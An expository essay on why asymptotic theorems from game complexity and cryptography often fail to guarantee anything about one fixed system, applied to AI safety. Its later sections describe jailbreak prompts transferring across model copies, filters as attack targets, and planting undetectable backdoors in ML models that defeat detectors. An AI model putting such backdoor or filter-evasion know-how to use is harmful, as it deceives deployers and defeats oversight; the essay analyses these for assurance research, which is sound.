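# Asymptotic results and guarantees for a single AI system

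## Why theorists study families of problems, and what a single AI system needs

An asymptotic result describes what happens as some quantity, such as the length of a cryptographic key or the width of a neural network, grows without limit. Much of theoretical computer science consists of such results, and researchers who want mathematical assurance about the safety of AI have borrowed heavily from it. But anyone who deploys an AI system needs to know whether one particular model, with a fixed number of weights and a finite running time, will do something harmful. A theorem about unlimited growth may not apply to that model. This problem is older than AI, and board games provide a simple example.

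### Why the board has to grow

In chess, as in the other games Fraenkel describes in *Combinatorial Games* (1996), two players alternate moves, with no hidden information and no dice. The 8×8 board allows finitely many positions, and each is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. In principle, a table could list the result of every position, and a program with that table would play perfectly without calculating anything. Lichtenstein and Sipser made this point about Go in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980). Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². Nobody could store a table that large, but because it is finite, the 19×19 game is trivial in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Lichtenstein and Sipser therefore moved the game to an n×n board, kept the other rules, and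 proved their hardness result there.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein did the same for chess in 1981, proving that computing a perfect strategy on an n×n board takes time exponential in n. The online catalogue *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* lists chess as a finite game whose n×n generalisations are "EXPTIME-complete", meaning they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

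Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* where the hardness comes from. For any program that runs in limited memory, one can set up a position on a moderately larger board so that the player to move wins exactly when the program ends with the desired answer. Anyone who could evaluate such positions quickly could therefore quickly answer any question that such a program can answer. Bigger programs need bigger boards, so a standard 64-square board can encode only very small ones.

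Strictly, these results imply nothing about ordinary 8×8 chess. Regan writes that they "do not dictate high complexity" at N = 8, though he takes them as a strong hint of it and cites endgame tables as evidence. The tables of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces fill 140 terabytes, and their longest forced win takes 545 moves. But the hint is fallible, because checkers on n×n boards is also EXPTIME-complete, yet researchers have proved that the ordinary 8×8 game is a draw when played perfectly from its starting position. The 1981 theorem also concerns perfect play from arbitrary positions, so it doesn't cover programs that sometimes err, and chess programs have ratings far above any human champion's without playing perfectly. Lichtenstein and Sipser similarly conceded that their Go result had no evident relevance to a game that begins on an empty board.

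Chess can also be generalized to larger boards in more than one way. Ordinary chess allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Regan reports that if this limit grows moderately with the board, n×n chess is complete for polynomial space, and theorists believe but have not proved that such problems are intractable. Without any such rule, the game provably needs exponential time. The 8×8 game does not determine how the rule should grow. Anyone who wants a theorem about a particular neural network has a similar choice, since they can make the network wider, make it deeper or train it on more data, and each option places it in a different family with its own theorems.

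### The vocabulary of growth

An *instance* is one concrete question, such as who wins from a given position on a given board. A *problem family* is an infinite collection of instances whose size can grow without limit. The *scaling parameter* is the quantity that grows in a theorem. In generalised chess, it is the side length n of the board.

Theorists compare rates of growth with big-O notation. A running time f(n) on inputs of size n is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n above n₀. Growth is *polynomial* if f(n) is O(nᵏ) for some fixed k, and *exponential* if n appears in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. The definition of big-O deliberately leaves c and n₀ unspecified, so a true big-O statement would remain true if the values of f at the first billion sizes were replaced with any others.

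Theorists classify probabilities in the same way. A function is *negligible* if, for every polynomial p, it eventually falls below 1/p(n); 2⁻ⁿ is the standard example. It is *noticeable* if it eventually stays above 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. At a given n, a negligible function can be much larger than a noticeable one. At n = 256, the negligible function 2^(−n/100) is about 0.17, while the noticeable function n⁻¹⁰ is 2⁻⁸⁰, less than one in 10²⁴. The negligible function becomes the smaller of the two only when n exceeds about 13,750.

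The *error tolerance* ε is the error or share of failures that a guarantee allows, and δ is the probability that the guarantee does not hold. If a test shows with 99% confidence that a model errs on at most 2% of inputs, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01.

### What theorists gain

Theorists accept the open constants because the resulting theorems hold across different hardware. A processor twice as fast changes only c, so a theorem from 1981 still applies to machines built decades later. The theorems also let theorists predict an algorithm's behaviour without running it, which Lipton, in *Galactic Algorithms* (2010), counts among the great achievements of complexity theory.

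Families also make it possible to define hardness. For any single yes-or-no question, either "print yes" or "print no" is a very fast program that gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. A family contains questions of every size, so no finite list of stored answers can cover them all, and it becomes meaningful to call the problem hard.

Theorists also study families of problems because proofs about them can be combined. Lichtenstein and Sipser's proof about Go is a chain of translations. They started from logical formulas in which two opponents in effect take turns setting variables to true or false. They turned each formula into a game in which players move along the arrows of a graph until one of them is stuck. Then they redrew the graph so that no arrows crossed, and built it out of Go stones as a system of pipes through which a nearly surrounded white group has to escape.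 Each translation enlarges the problem by at most a polynomial factor. A polynomial of a polynomial is also a polynomial, so any fixed number of translations together still enlarges the problem by at most a polynomial factor. Similarly, a negligible probability of error stays negligible when multiplied by a polynomial number of attempts.

A polynomial increase in problem size can be very large in actual numbers. Three successive translations that each square the size of the problem increase it from 256 to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

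### What goes missing at one size

Suppose a quadratic algorithm takes 10⁶·n² steps and a cubic algorithm for the same task takes n³. The quadratic algorithm is asymptotically better, but it takes fewer steps only when n exceeds 10⁶. At n = 256, it needs about 6.6 × 10¹⁰ steps and the cubic algorithm needs about 1.7 × 10⁷, so the quadratic algorithm is some 3,900 times slower.

Lipton calls the extreme cases *galactic algorithms*, a term he got from Kenneth Regan, who wrote the chess survey. A galactic algorithm has wonderful asymptotic behaviour, but nobody ever uses it to compute anything. For example, Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's theorem on graph minors yields polynomial-time tests for whether a graph contains certain forbidden patterns. The constants in the running times are so large that, as Lipton recalls, the theorist David Johnson said he would prefer an algorithm taking |V|⁷⁰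 steps, where |V| is the number of points in the graph, on any graph that fits into the known universe.

A small error tolerance can make an algorithm impractical even on a small problem. Lipton and two colleagues found a way to compute approximate equilibria of games in time n^(c·log n/ε²), where n is the size of the game and ε is how far the answer may be from a true equilibrium. With c = 1, natural logarithms, n = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10²³⁰ steps. Lipton still defends such results because they refute conjectures about what is impossible, supply techniques for usable algorithms, and sometimes become practical later.

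It is hard to say in advance where the line runs. Lipton put Volker Strassen's fast matrix multiplication method on his list, and Michael Mitzenmacher objected in the comments that his students program it every year. They switch back to ordinary multiplication for small blocks, and Strassen's method is faster from sizes in the tens. Other commenters replied that a carefully tuned version of the ordinary method suits modern processors so well that the crossover moves to 1,000 or beyond. One of them, assuming a tenfold advantage for the ordinary method, put it at 155,201. No one disputed the exponents, but the crossover also depends on the constants, which big-O notation discards to stay independent of the machine.

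Matrix multiplication has since provided a more dramatic example. The ordinary method takes about n³ operations. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that OpenAI claimed in October 2026 that algorithms can come arbitrarily close to an exponent of 9/4, and in November that none can go below it. OpenAI credited an unnamed internal model. (NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* gives a weaker October figure, 2.371177.) The claims are not settled. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun has claimed an exponent of 2, which would contradict the lower bound, and a search on 26 November found no published assessment of OpenAI's lower-bound proof by outside mathematicians. According to a summary relayed in Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, nobody has yet found a setting in which the October method runs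 faster.

OpenAI's November paper also contains a claim about every individual size, with an explicit constant. Multiplying two n×n matrices should take at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications and divisions, rounded up, which is 12 for 4×4 matrices. The best method that Kasanmascheff cites for complex 4×4 matrices, which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found in 2025, uses 48 multiplications. Even if OpenAI has the exponent exactly right, its bound doesn't settle where the minimum for 4×4 matrices lies between 12 and 48.

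### Limits, rates and constants

"The error vanishes as n grows" is a *limit*, and it is compatible with any error at the particular n one cares about. A *rate* adds how fast the error shrinks. If the error is O(1/√n), quadrupling n eventually halves the upper bound on it. A *concrete bound* also gives the constant. If the error is at most 3/√n for every n, then at n = 256 it is at most 0.19, which a user can act on.

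If the 3 is replaced by 1,000, the limit and the rate stay the same, but the bound at n = 256 becomes 62.5. The share of failures can't exceed 1, so this bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but rules out no possible outcome. It rules out some outcomes only when n is above 10⁶. Cryptographers, who have to choose one key length, developed "concrete security" for this reason.

Research on AI safety has often had to settle for guarantees that hold only in the limit. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "asymptotic guarantee" for a proof that a process given enough resources will meet a specification. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a stronger guarantee, safety over an agent's entire lifetime, may be too much to ask. Its author had already proved, under some assumptions, that a certain agent was asymptotically "benign" with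 probability 1, and wanted this stronger result. Suppose an agent correctly learns from observation what humanity would want on reflection. Some sequence of observations, however bizarre, would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a nonzero probability that they flip exactly the bits needed to encode that sequence. The agent is therefore not safe for its whole life with probability 1. It is presumably still asymptotically safe, because over a long run the share of flipped bits settles at a tiny average that a competent learner can allow for.

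Safety over a whole lifetime can't be guaranteed with certainty, and an agent that is safe in the limit could still cause a catastrophe in its first week. A commenter objected that the post had overlooked guarantees between these two, and asked for a bound showing that by time T the agent is ε-suboptimal, meaning that it falls short of the best possible behaviour by no more than ε, except with probability δ(ε,T). This δ should shrink as T grows and as the tolerance ε becomes looser. (The comment has δ rising with ε, evidently by mistake.) The chance of a failure caused by cosmic rays is included in δ, and a deployer can decide whether a δ of one in a billion is acceptable, whereas a bare limit provides no such probability to assess. The bound still doesn't cover what the agent does before T, while it is learning.

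Another contributor to the thread proposed delegative reinforcement learning for that early period. The agent hands the decision to an advisor whenever it is unsure that an action is safe. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, and that the advisor never enters an irrecoverable state and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. Under these assumptions, the agent's *regret*, its total shortfall against the best policy, has an upper bound. The contributor presented this as safety that is "not just" asymptotic, but explained the bound using another limit, based on how far ahead the agent plans rather than how long it has run. The agent comes close to optimal as its discount constant goes to 1, that is, as it gives more weight to the distant future.

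The participants disagreed about irreversible mistakes. Extending such bounds to more realistic environments seems to require that an agent can recover from its mistakes without losing too much, and one commenter objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. The reply was that most superficially reasonable actions have no very important irreversible consequences. That may well be true of ordinary life, but it is an empirical claim that no proof establishes, and it is least safe to assume for the powerful systems about which people most want a guarantee.

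### The order of "for all" and "there exists"

One reader of the post noticed that its key sentence could mean either that the agent is certain to be unsafe or only that it is not certain to be safe, and the author reworded the sentence. Readers can misread a theorem in a similar way if they mistake the order of its quantifiers, "for all" and "there exists".

Suppose Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails, and Ben wins if the choices match. For every choice Ann makes, Ben has a winning choice, because he can wait and copy her. But no single choice by Ben wins against every choice Ann could make. The difference between these two statements is who has to commit first. The logical formulas in Lichtenstein and Sipser's proof are longer games of this kind.

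In generalised chess, a program can play perfectly and fast on any given board size if it has the table for that size built in. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that no single program can do this for every size. Theorists call a method *non-uniform* if it may change with the size, as the tables do, and *uniform* if one program must work for all sizes.

In safety work, the order of "for every" and "there is" decides whether a result is useful. "For every flawed model there is a test that exposes the flaw" does not help an auditor who must choose the tests before knowing the flaw, whereas a single test that exposed every flaw would be very useful. Thresholds can hide the same problem. Even if every efficient attacker fails once the key is long enough, the required length may differ between attackers, so there may be no single length that stops them all.

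### Five questions for every case

Before anyone applies a result about a family to one system, five things need settling. The 1981 chess theorem is a convenient first subject.

- **What grows?** The side of the board.
- **What is fixed?** The way the pieces move, and the demand for a correct verdict on every position, however artificial.
- **How much error does the result tolerate?** None. A program that misjudges one position in a billion has not solved the problem, though it might beat every player alive.
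- **In what order do the quantifiers come?** For every fast program there is a position that defeats it, and the position may differ from program to program.
- **What is left when one puts in the numbers?** At n = 8, no lower limit on the work at all. The exponential growth is compatible with a quick solution on 64 squares, and the evidence that chess is hard there comes from the 140 terabytes of endgame tables.

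## Cryptography: from growing key lengths to one cipher and one hash function

Cryptographers faced the gap between results about a family of systems and guarantees about a single system early, because a bank or a web browser has to encrypt with one cipher at one key length. Most such encryption relies on a *block cipher*, which uses a secret key to scramble a fixed-length block of data so that only someone with the key can unscramble it. AES-128, a version of the Advanced Encryption Standard, has a 128-bit key and a 128-bit block.

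### Security in the limit

*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000, the full version of a 1997 conference paper) defines security through a game. The attacker submits pairs of equal-length messages, a left one and a right one. It receives the encryption of either the left message every time or the right message every time, and has to work out which. Its *advantage* is the probability that it answers "right" when the right messages are encrypted, minus the probability that it answers "right" when the left ones are. An attacker that guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one that is always correct has an advantage of 1.

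The asymptotic definition adds a *security parameter* k, usually the length of the key. A scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time is polynomial in k has an advantage that is negligible in k. The recipe for building the scheme stays fixed as k grows. The key length needed may differ from one attacker to the next, because the definition puts "for every attacker" before "there is a key length".

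AES-128 has a fixed key length, so it has no k that can grow. Its designers did not specify a version with a 10,000-bit key, and there are many ways to extend the cipher to longer keys, just as there are many ways to extend the fifty-move rule in chess. The definition, taken literally, gives the absurd result that AES-128 and every other cipher of fixed size are broken. An attacker can find an AES-128 key by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and since 2¹²⁸ is a constant, this attack runs in constant time.

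### Time, queries and advantage

Bellare and colleagues therefore kept the game but dropped the asymptotic limit. They argue that being interested only in polynomial-time reductions is like being interested only in whether a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, which would leave out most of the study of algorithms. Their concrete version has explicit numbers for the attacker's running time t, the number of queries q it makes, and the largest advantage ε that any attacker within those bounds can achieve. They count the length of the attacker's program as part of t. They keep t and q separate because an attacker can buy more computers but has to get encrypted messages from the victim.

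At a fixed size, a cipher has some ε for every choice of t and q, rather than being simply secure or insecure, and the user decides which values are tolerable.

Nobody can prove what these values are for AES. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) describes what cryptographers do instead. They define the insecurity of a cipher as the best advantage an attacker can have in distinguishing it, under a secret random key, from a random permutation of the blocks. They prove a theorem that bounds the insecurity of a larger protocol in terms of the insecurity of the cipher. Then they conjecture a value for the cipher, because experts have attacked it for many years with little success. They make the conjecture about the cipher rather than about each protocol because experts have time to study AES intensively, but not the hundreds of protocols that use it.

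Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway offered a conjecture of this kind for AES, which Bernstein and Lange quote:

ε ≤ c₁ · (t/T)/2¹²⁸ + c₂ · q/2¹²⁸

T is the time for one AES computation, so t/T is roughly the number of keys the attacker could try. Nobody could refute the conjecture if c₁ and c₂ were left open, and Bernstein and Lange suggest setting both to a small number such as 3. An attacker that does the work of 2⁸⁰ AES computations and makes 2³² queries should then have an advantage of at most about 10⁻¹⁴.

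### One bound at two block sizes

Messages are usually longer than one block. In *cipher block chaining* (CBC), the sender combines each block of the message with the previous block of ciphertext using bitwise XOR, then encrypts the result. The chain starts from a random block, which the sender transmits unencrypted.

The CBC proof first treats the cipher as a random function and then corrects for the difference. Under one key, a cipher never sends two different blocks to the same output, whereas a random function occasionally does. Among q outputs there are q(q−1)/2 pairs, and each pair coincides with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the block length in bits. The correction is therefore at most q²/2ⁿ⁺¹. Bellare and colleagues state it in exactly this form, and their theorem for CBC is

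ε(CBC) ≤ 2·ε(cipher) + q²/2ⁿ⁺¹ + (q² − q)/2ⁿ

where q is now the total number of encrypted blocks. (Their proof doubles the insecurity of the random-function version, which would make the middle term q²/2ⁿ. This doesn't affect anything below.) The last term covers collisions between the inputs to the cipher. Bellare and colleagues also give an attack that comes within a constant factor of it. With q = 2³², the numbers are as follows.

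| | 64-bit block | 128-bit block |
|---|---|---|
| Data encrypted | 34 GB | 69 GB |
| q²/2ⁿ⁺¹ | 1/2 | 2⁻⁶⁵ |
| (q² − q)/2ⁿ | just under 1 | just under 2⁻⁶⁴ |
| Advantage of the known attack, at least | 0.316 | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |

For the 64-bit cipher, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore vacuous, even if the cipher has no weakness. That alone doesn't show that the encryption is insecure, but the attack does. The attacker submits 2³² pairs of one-block messages, in which the left message is always zero and the right messages are all different. By then there is a good chance that two of the random starting blocks are the same. If they are, the attacker compares the two corresponding ciphertexts, which match only if it has been receiving encryptions of zero.

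For the 128-bit cipher, both terms are so small that the conjecture about AES accounts for nearly all of the total, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The middle term, q²/2ⁿ⁺¹, reaches 1/2 only after 2⁶⁴ blocks, or about 300 million terabytes. An asymptotic theorem can't distinguish the two ciphers, because this term is negligible in n for any polynomial q.

Bhargavan and Leurent (2016) found in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* that Internet protocols such as TLS, which protects web traffic, still widely supported Triple-DES and Blowfish, two older ciphers with 64-bit blocks. Practitioners knew about collisions between ciphertext blocks but had dismissed them as impractical, since an attacker must already know part of the message and gains only a few secret bits per gigabyte. In CBC mode, if two ciphertext blocks are equal, the inputs to the cipher were equal too, so the XOR of the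 two message blocks equals the XOR of the two preceding ciphertext blocks, which anyone on the line can see. An attacker who knows one of the message blocks can then compute the other, which may contain a password.

The remedy is to change the key well before encrypting 2³² blocks. In their conference slides, Bhargavan and Leurent quote Rogaway giving this advice in 2011, along with an ISO committee document that sets the maximum at 2^(n/2) blocks and describes the cipher as safe within that limit. But at q = 2^(n/2) the term q²/2ⁿ⁺¹ equals 1/2 for every n, so the guarantee no longer holds at the committee's limit. TLS libraries and browsers didn't change keys at all. In Bhargavan and Leurent's demonstration, malicious JavaScript generated the traffic, and the attack took less than two days, according to a statement quoted by the security company Pindrop.

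### Reductions that lose too much

The CBC theorem is a *reduction*, meaning that it turns any attack on CBC into an attack on the cipher. The factor 2 in front of ε(cipher) means that little is lost in the conversion, so cryptographers call the reduction *tight*. Loose reductions lose far more, and Bellare and colleagues warn that their users must accept either less assurance or larger parameters and slower programs.

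The standard example is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that should look random. The user picks a large number N that is the product of two primes, repeatedly squares a number modulo N, and outputs a few of the lowest bits after each squaring. *Concrete Security of the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Generator* (Sidorenko and Schoenmakers, 2005) recounts that two groups independently proved that a user can safely take O(log log N) bits per squaring, meaning that anyone who could tell the output from random bits in polynomial time could also factor N in polynomial time. For an N of 1,024 bits, log₂ log₂ N is 10. But the O hides a constant, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the safe number at this size is 10, 1 or none.

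In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes look back on fifteen years of their papers criticising "proofs" of security. One of their objections was that people cited the security theorem for the Blum-Blum-Shub generator in support of generators of practical size, where the reduction loses so much that the theorem rules out no realistic attacker.

To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented round numbers, that a user generates one megabyte, or about 2²³ bits, and wants no attacker to have an advantage above 2⁻⁷. Suppose the reduction factors N by running the attacker (2²³ · 2⁷)² = 2⁶⁰ times. The formula that Bellare and Rogaway used for RSA, e^(1.923·(ln N)^(1/3)·(ln ln N)^(2/3)), with a leading constant of 1, gives about 2⁸⁷ steps to factor a 1,024-bit N. The proof then excludes only attackers that need fewer than 2²⁷ steps, which a laptop completes in under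 a second. If the reduction needs the fourth power instead of the square, it runs the attacker 2¹²⁰ times, and the proof excludes only attackers that finish in less than 2⁻³³ of a step. This bound is vacuous, but both reductions are polynomial and support the same asymptotic theorem.

A larger N can restore the guarantee, but it makes the generator slower. With the square, a 3,072-bit N rules out attacks of up to about 2⁷⁹ steps. With the fourth power, N needs about 7,400 bits for a similar level, and each squaring takes about fifty times as long as at 1,024 bits if the program uses ordinary multiplication. This does not show that the generator is weak at 1,024 bits, since a loose reduction may only reflect a clumsy proof. With 64-bit blocks, by contrast, an actual attack matches the bad bound.

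Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, answered the first of these critiques in an angry essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). Koblitz and Menezes had written that the theorem-proof paradigm "is often of limited relevance" to cryptography, which Goldreich calls "utterly wrong". He argues mainly that a designer's intuition about normal conditions is a poor guide, because an attacker acts after the design is finished, looks for whatever the designer failed to imagine, and pushes the system into untypical states. He thinks the only assumptions a designer can justify about an attacker are limits on its computing power.

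Goldreich also rejects the complaint that a proof resting on an unproven assumption is no better than assuming the system secure, because people can judge a simple assumption more reliably than a complex one. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When researchers first defined these proofs, they did not know whether any existed for hard problems, and uninformed intuition suggested that none did. A theorem then showed that they exist if one-way functions do. Most people find it plausible that there are such functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

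These are good reasons to prefer proof to intuition, but they don't supply the missing guarantee at 1,024 bits. The objection to Blum-Blum-Shub comes from writing out the constants in the theorem, not from intuition. Goldreich himself asks practitioners to state their goals and assumptions clearly, and to prove that the assumptions imply the goals. A loose reduction does not meet that standard if the goal is to resist 2⁸⁰ steps of work at one particular N.

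### A program that prints a collision

A *hash function* turns a string of any length into a short string of fixed length. It is *collision-resistant* if attackers can't find two different strings with the same output. Digital signature programs rely on collision resistance because they sign the output instead of the full message. A signature on one message is therefore also valid for any other message with the same output.

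For every fixed hash function, there is an efficient program that outputs a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) explains why this prevents us from defining collision resistance as the absence of such a program. If outputs have n bits, there are 2ⁿ possible outputs but 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of length at most n, so two of these strings must share an output. A program that contains this pair and prints it is short and runs in time proportional to n. For a good hash function, nobody knows which program this is, but its existence is enough to violate the definition. According to the blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance*, calling SHA-512, a widely used function with 512-bit outputs, collision-resistant means in practice that, as far as anyone can tell, no human being knows an algorithm that outputs a collision.

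Theorists traditionally solved the problem by defining a family of hash functions, one for each value of a public key, and requiring that an attacker fail on a function drawn at random. The attacker's program has to exist before the draw, so a collision stored in it would usually be for the wrong function. Rogaway objects that this misdescribes functions such as SHA-1. NIST, the American standards institute, published SHA-1 as a single function and never claimed to have drawn it at random, and attackers want a collision in that function.

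One can also let the output length n grow and ask for a single program that finds collisions at every length. A finite program can't store infinitely many collisions, so this definition avoids the paradox if attackers are uniform in the sense of the previous section. But it implies nothing about 512-bit outputs, and Rogaway prefers a concrete treatment because widely used hash functions have fixed sizes.

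Rogaway's repair changes the form of the theorem. The usual form is "if an effective attacker on the protocol exists, then an effective collision-finder exists". For a fixed hash function the second half is always true, so the theorem has no content. Rogaway gives the collision-finder explicitly, as a program that uses the attacker as a part. The theorem then means that anyone who knows how to break the protocol also knows how to find a collision. In the strongest version, having the attacker as a working device is enough, even without understanding how it works inside.

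For signatures, the construction goes as follows. The collision-finder C generates its own pair of keys and starts the attacker A. Whenever A asks for a signature on a message, C hashes the message, signs the result and keeps a record. Eventually A outputs a forgery, a new message with a valid signature. If the new message has the same hash as one that C has already signed, C has its collision. If the hash is new, A has forged a signature in the underlying scheme that signs the short strings, and a similar program B exploits that. Since every forgery is of one kind or the other,

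advantage of B + advantage of C ≥ advantage of A.

If A succeeds 30% of the time, either B or C succeeds at least 15% of the time, and both take only slightly longer than A. The statement has no growing parameter and holds for SHA-512 as it stands. Usefully, the same pair of programs B and C works for every attacker, and Rogaway writes out both in the proof.

Rogaway acknowledges that the theorem provides no evidence that collisions in a given function are hard to find, and notes that researchers had recently mounted a series of successful attacks on MD5, SHA-1 and their relatives. But he shows that a proof can still be useful when the underlying claim is about human knowledge. If people take a hundred years to learn how to solve the underlying problem, the protocol is safe for those hundred years, even if a fast solution exists.

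### The uncounted cost of finding an attack

The concrete definition of a cipher's security has a milder form of the same defect. It takes the best advantage achieved by any attacker that exists, including attackers nobody could find. The time t includes the attacker's running time and program length, but not the work of writing the program. Bernstein and Lange used this omission to refute the standard conjectures about AES, assuming some well-tested heuristics.

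Bernstein and Lange's first attack needs little enough computation to be run in practice. The attacker asks for the encryptions of two fixed blocks, feeds the 256-bit result into the hash function MD5, and outputs the first bit. With a random permutation, this bit is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1. But AES-128 has only 2¹²⁸ keys, and the share of them that lead to a 1 will differ from one half by chance, just as 100 coin tosses seldom give exactly 50 heads. Bernstein and Lange estimate that the attack's advantage is almost certainly above 2⁻⁸⁰. With both constants set to 3, the conjecture allows an advantage of only about 2⁻¹²⁵ for this little computation. An advantage of 2⁻⁸⁰ is therefore enough to make the conjecture false, although it is useless to an attacker.

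Martin Hellman introduced a method that gives the attacker a much larger advantage by using tables. It relies on a function that turns one key into another by encrypting a fixed block under the key and flipping a few fixed bits of the result. Repeating this produces a chain of keys. Before the attack, someone computes about 2⁴³ chains, each about 2⁴³ steps long, and stores only the ends. To find a secret key, the attacker takes the victim's encryption of the fixed block, continues the chain from there, and looks for a stored end. A match leads back to the key. One table covers about 2⁸⁵ of the 2¹²⁸ keys, so it usually fails, but the attacker can tell when it has failed and try another table with different flipped bits. After about 2⁴³ tables, success is likely, and the total running time is about 2⁸⁵, well below 2¹²⁸.

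Filling the tables takes about 2¹²⁸ AES computations, as much work as trying every key. The standard definition doesn't count that work, which changes the CBC calculation above. For an attacker limited to the work of 2⁸⁰ AES computations, the conjecture gave an advantage of about 10⁻¹⁴. Bernstein and Lange's formula for the work of a table-based attack puts the actual advantage under that definition at around 2.5%.

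The gap is stranger for P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The usual attack on it takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Bernstein and Lange describe one that takes 2⁸⁶, but only after a preparation of about 2¹⁷⁰ steps, some four trillion times as many as the usual attack. They write that "Users have nothing to worry about", since nobody can carry out this work. The fault is in the definition, which counts an impossible attack as an easy one.

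One remedy would be to return to families and require a single attack program that works at every key length. Bernstein and Lange recommend against this, and remark that an earlier proposal of this kind gives up on defining the strength of AES. They prefer to measure an attack by the area of the chip multiplied by the time it runs. A huge table then needs a huge chip, and precomputation loses essentially all its benefit for attacks with a substantial chance of success. They also recommend requiring that attacks be constructive. Both changes keep the cipher's sizes fixed and are meant to define more accurately what an attacker can do with it.

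### A program that prints a harmful prompt

Suppose a prompt counts as harmful if a language model responds to it with forbidden output at least half the time. If at least one harmful prompt fits into the model's input, then a program that contains this prompt and prints it is short and fast, however hard the prompt would be to find. So we can't get assurance about the model by proving that no efficient program outputs a harmful prompt, unless no harmful prompt exists.

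If no harmful prompt exists, the claim is true however much computing time the attacker has. The counting argument that guarantees bad inputs for a hash function does not apply to models, so one could in principle prove that a particular model has no harmful prompts, without relying on computational hardness.

Using a family of models helps only partly. One could treat the random choices in training as the public key and claim that any fixed, efficient search program, given the weights from a random training run, will usually fail to find a harmful prompt. This is a meaningful claim about the training process, but it is false if a single prompt works on the models from most runs, because a program could just print that prompt. Even if the claim is true, the deployed model may be one of the exceptions.

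The logical part of Rogaway's repair does carry over. Suppose a developer adds a filter that inspects each of the model's answers and blocks the harmful ones. One can turn any attacker that finds prompts whose harmful answers get past the filter into a program that runs the attacker, gives its prompt to the model, and outputs the answer. Each time the attacker succeeds, the program outputs a harmful text that the filter has wrongly passed. The reduction is tight, since it adds only one run of the model and the program succeeds with the same probability as the attacker. The reduction only requires running the attacker, so it also covers an attacker that is an AI system nobody understands.

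But the conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that people can't find errors in the filter. Experts attack a published hash function for years, and anyone can confirm a collision by computing two outputs, yet several functions thought secure have been broken. A filter is harder to test this way, because its developer may retrain it every few months and people have to judge whether a given text is harmful. Goldreich's advice to rest a proof on simple and familiar assumptions is also hard to follow here, because "this filter makes no findable errors" is about as complicated as the claim it is meant to support. Cryptographers can make bad inputs provably hard to find by deliberately building a hard problem into a network, as in a hidden backdoor, but ordinary training gives no reason to expect such a problem.

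Human ignorance also protects a hash function better than it protects a model. The chance that 2⁶⁴ random messages contain a collision under a 256-bit hash function is at most 2⁻¹²⁹, by the same formula as for the block cipher, so nobody will find one by accident. But users who aren't attacking a model may type something that triggers a harmful answer. Even if no expert knows of such a prompt, that doesn't bound how often this happens.

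Uncounted preparation also matters more for a model than for a cipher. Nobody will ever carry out the 2¹²⁸ AES computations needed to fill Hellman's tables, but a search for a harmful prompt may be feasible. Once one person has found such a prompt, anyone can use it against every copy of the model with the same weights. A developer would therefore need a lower bound on the total computation required to find a harmful prompt, including preparation, and an upper bound on how often harmful answers occur in ordinary use.

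## Hidden backdoors in neural networks: proofs that rest on a security parameter

A dishonest developer can plant a *backdoor* in a neural network, a modification that changes the model's behavior only on inputs that carry a particular *trigger*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company can use a secret key to work out how to alter the last digits of the requested amount in any application so that the model approves the loan, and it sells this service to applicants. Random tests won't expose the scheme, because the right digits almost never turn up by chance.

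### What the 2022 theorems establish

The attacker has two algorithms. The first trains a classifier and outputs a key. The second takes an input and the key, and returns a nearby input that the classifier puts in the opposite class. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no polynomial-time detector can distinguish the attacker's classifiers from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage. Both kinds of classifier form families indexed by a security parameter n, as in the asymptotic definition of a cipher's security.

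The broader theorem concerns *black-box* tests, which can only run the model on chosen inputs. If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect. Someone who reads the weights may see that the model has a backdoor, but can't efficiently find a single input on which it differs from the original model.

A *white-box* detector also has access to the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability against such detectors only for particular training algorithms. The main one, random Fourier features, trains a network with one hidden layer by drawing that layer's weights at random and fitting only the output layer. For inputs with d coordinates and any constant c, there is a backdoor that can flip the classification of any input by changing at most d^(1/c) coordinates, and no polynomial-time white-box detector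 can detect it. The theorem assumes that at least one of two problems about short vectors in lattices has worst cases that quantum computers can't solve efficiently. It also assumes that no valid input lies too close to the classifier's decision boundary.

In both theorems, a single backdoor defeats every efficient detector if n is large enough. As with key lengths, the n required may differ between detectors, and neither theorem gives a number for it.

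This gap is easy to close for the black-box theorem. The inputs need to be longer than n bits, and the proof is a tight reduction to forging digital signatures. Banks and browsers already rely on signature schemes of fixed size, and cryptographers have estimated the concrete security of these schemes, so a version of the theorem with specific numbers would apply to models of ordinary size.

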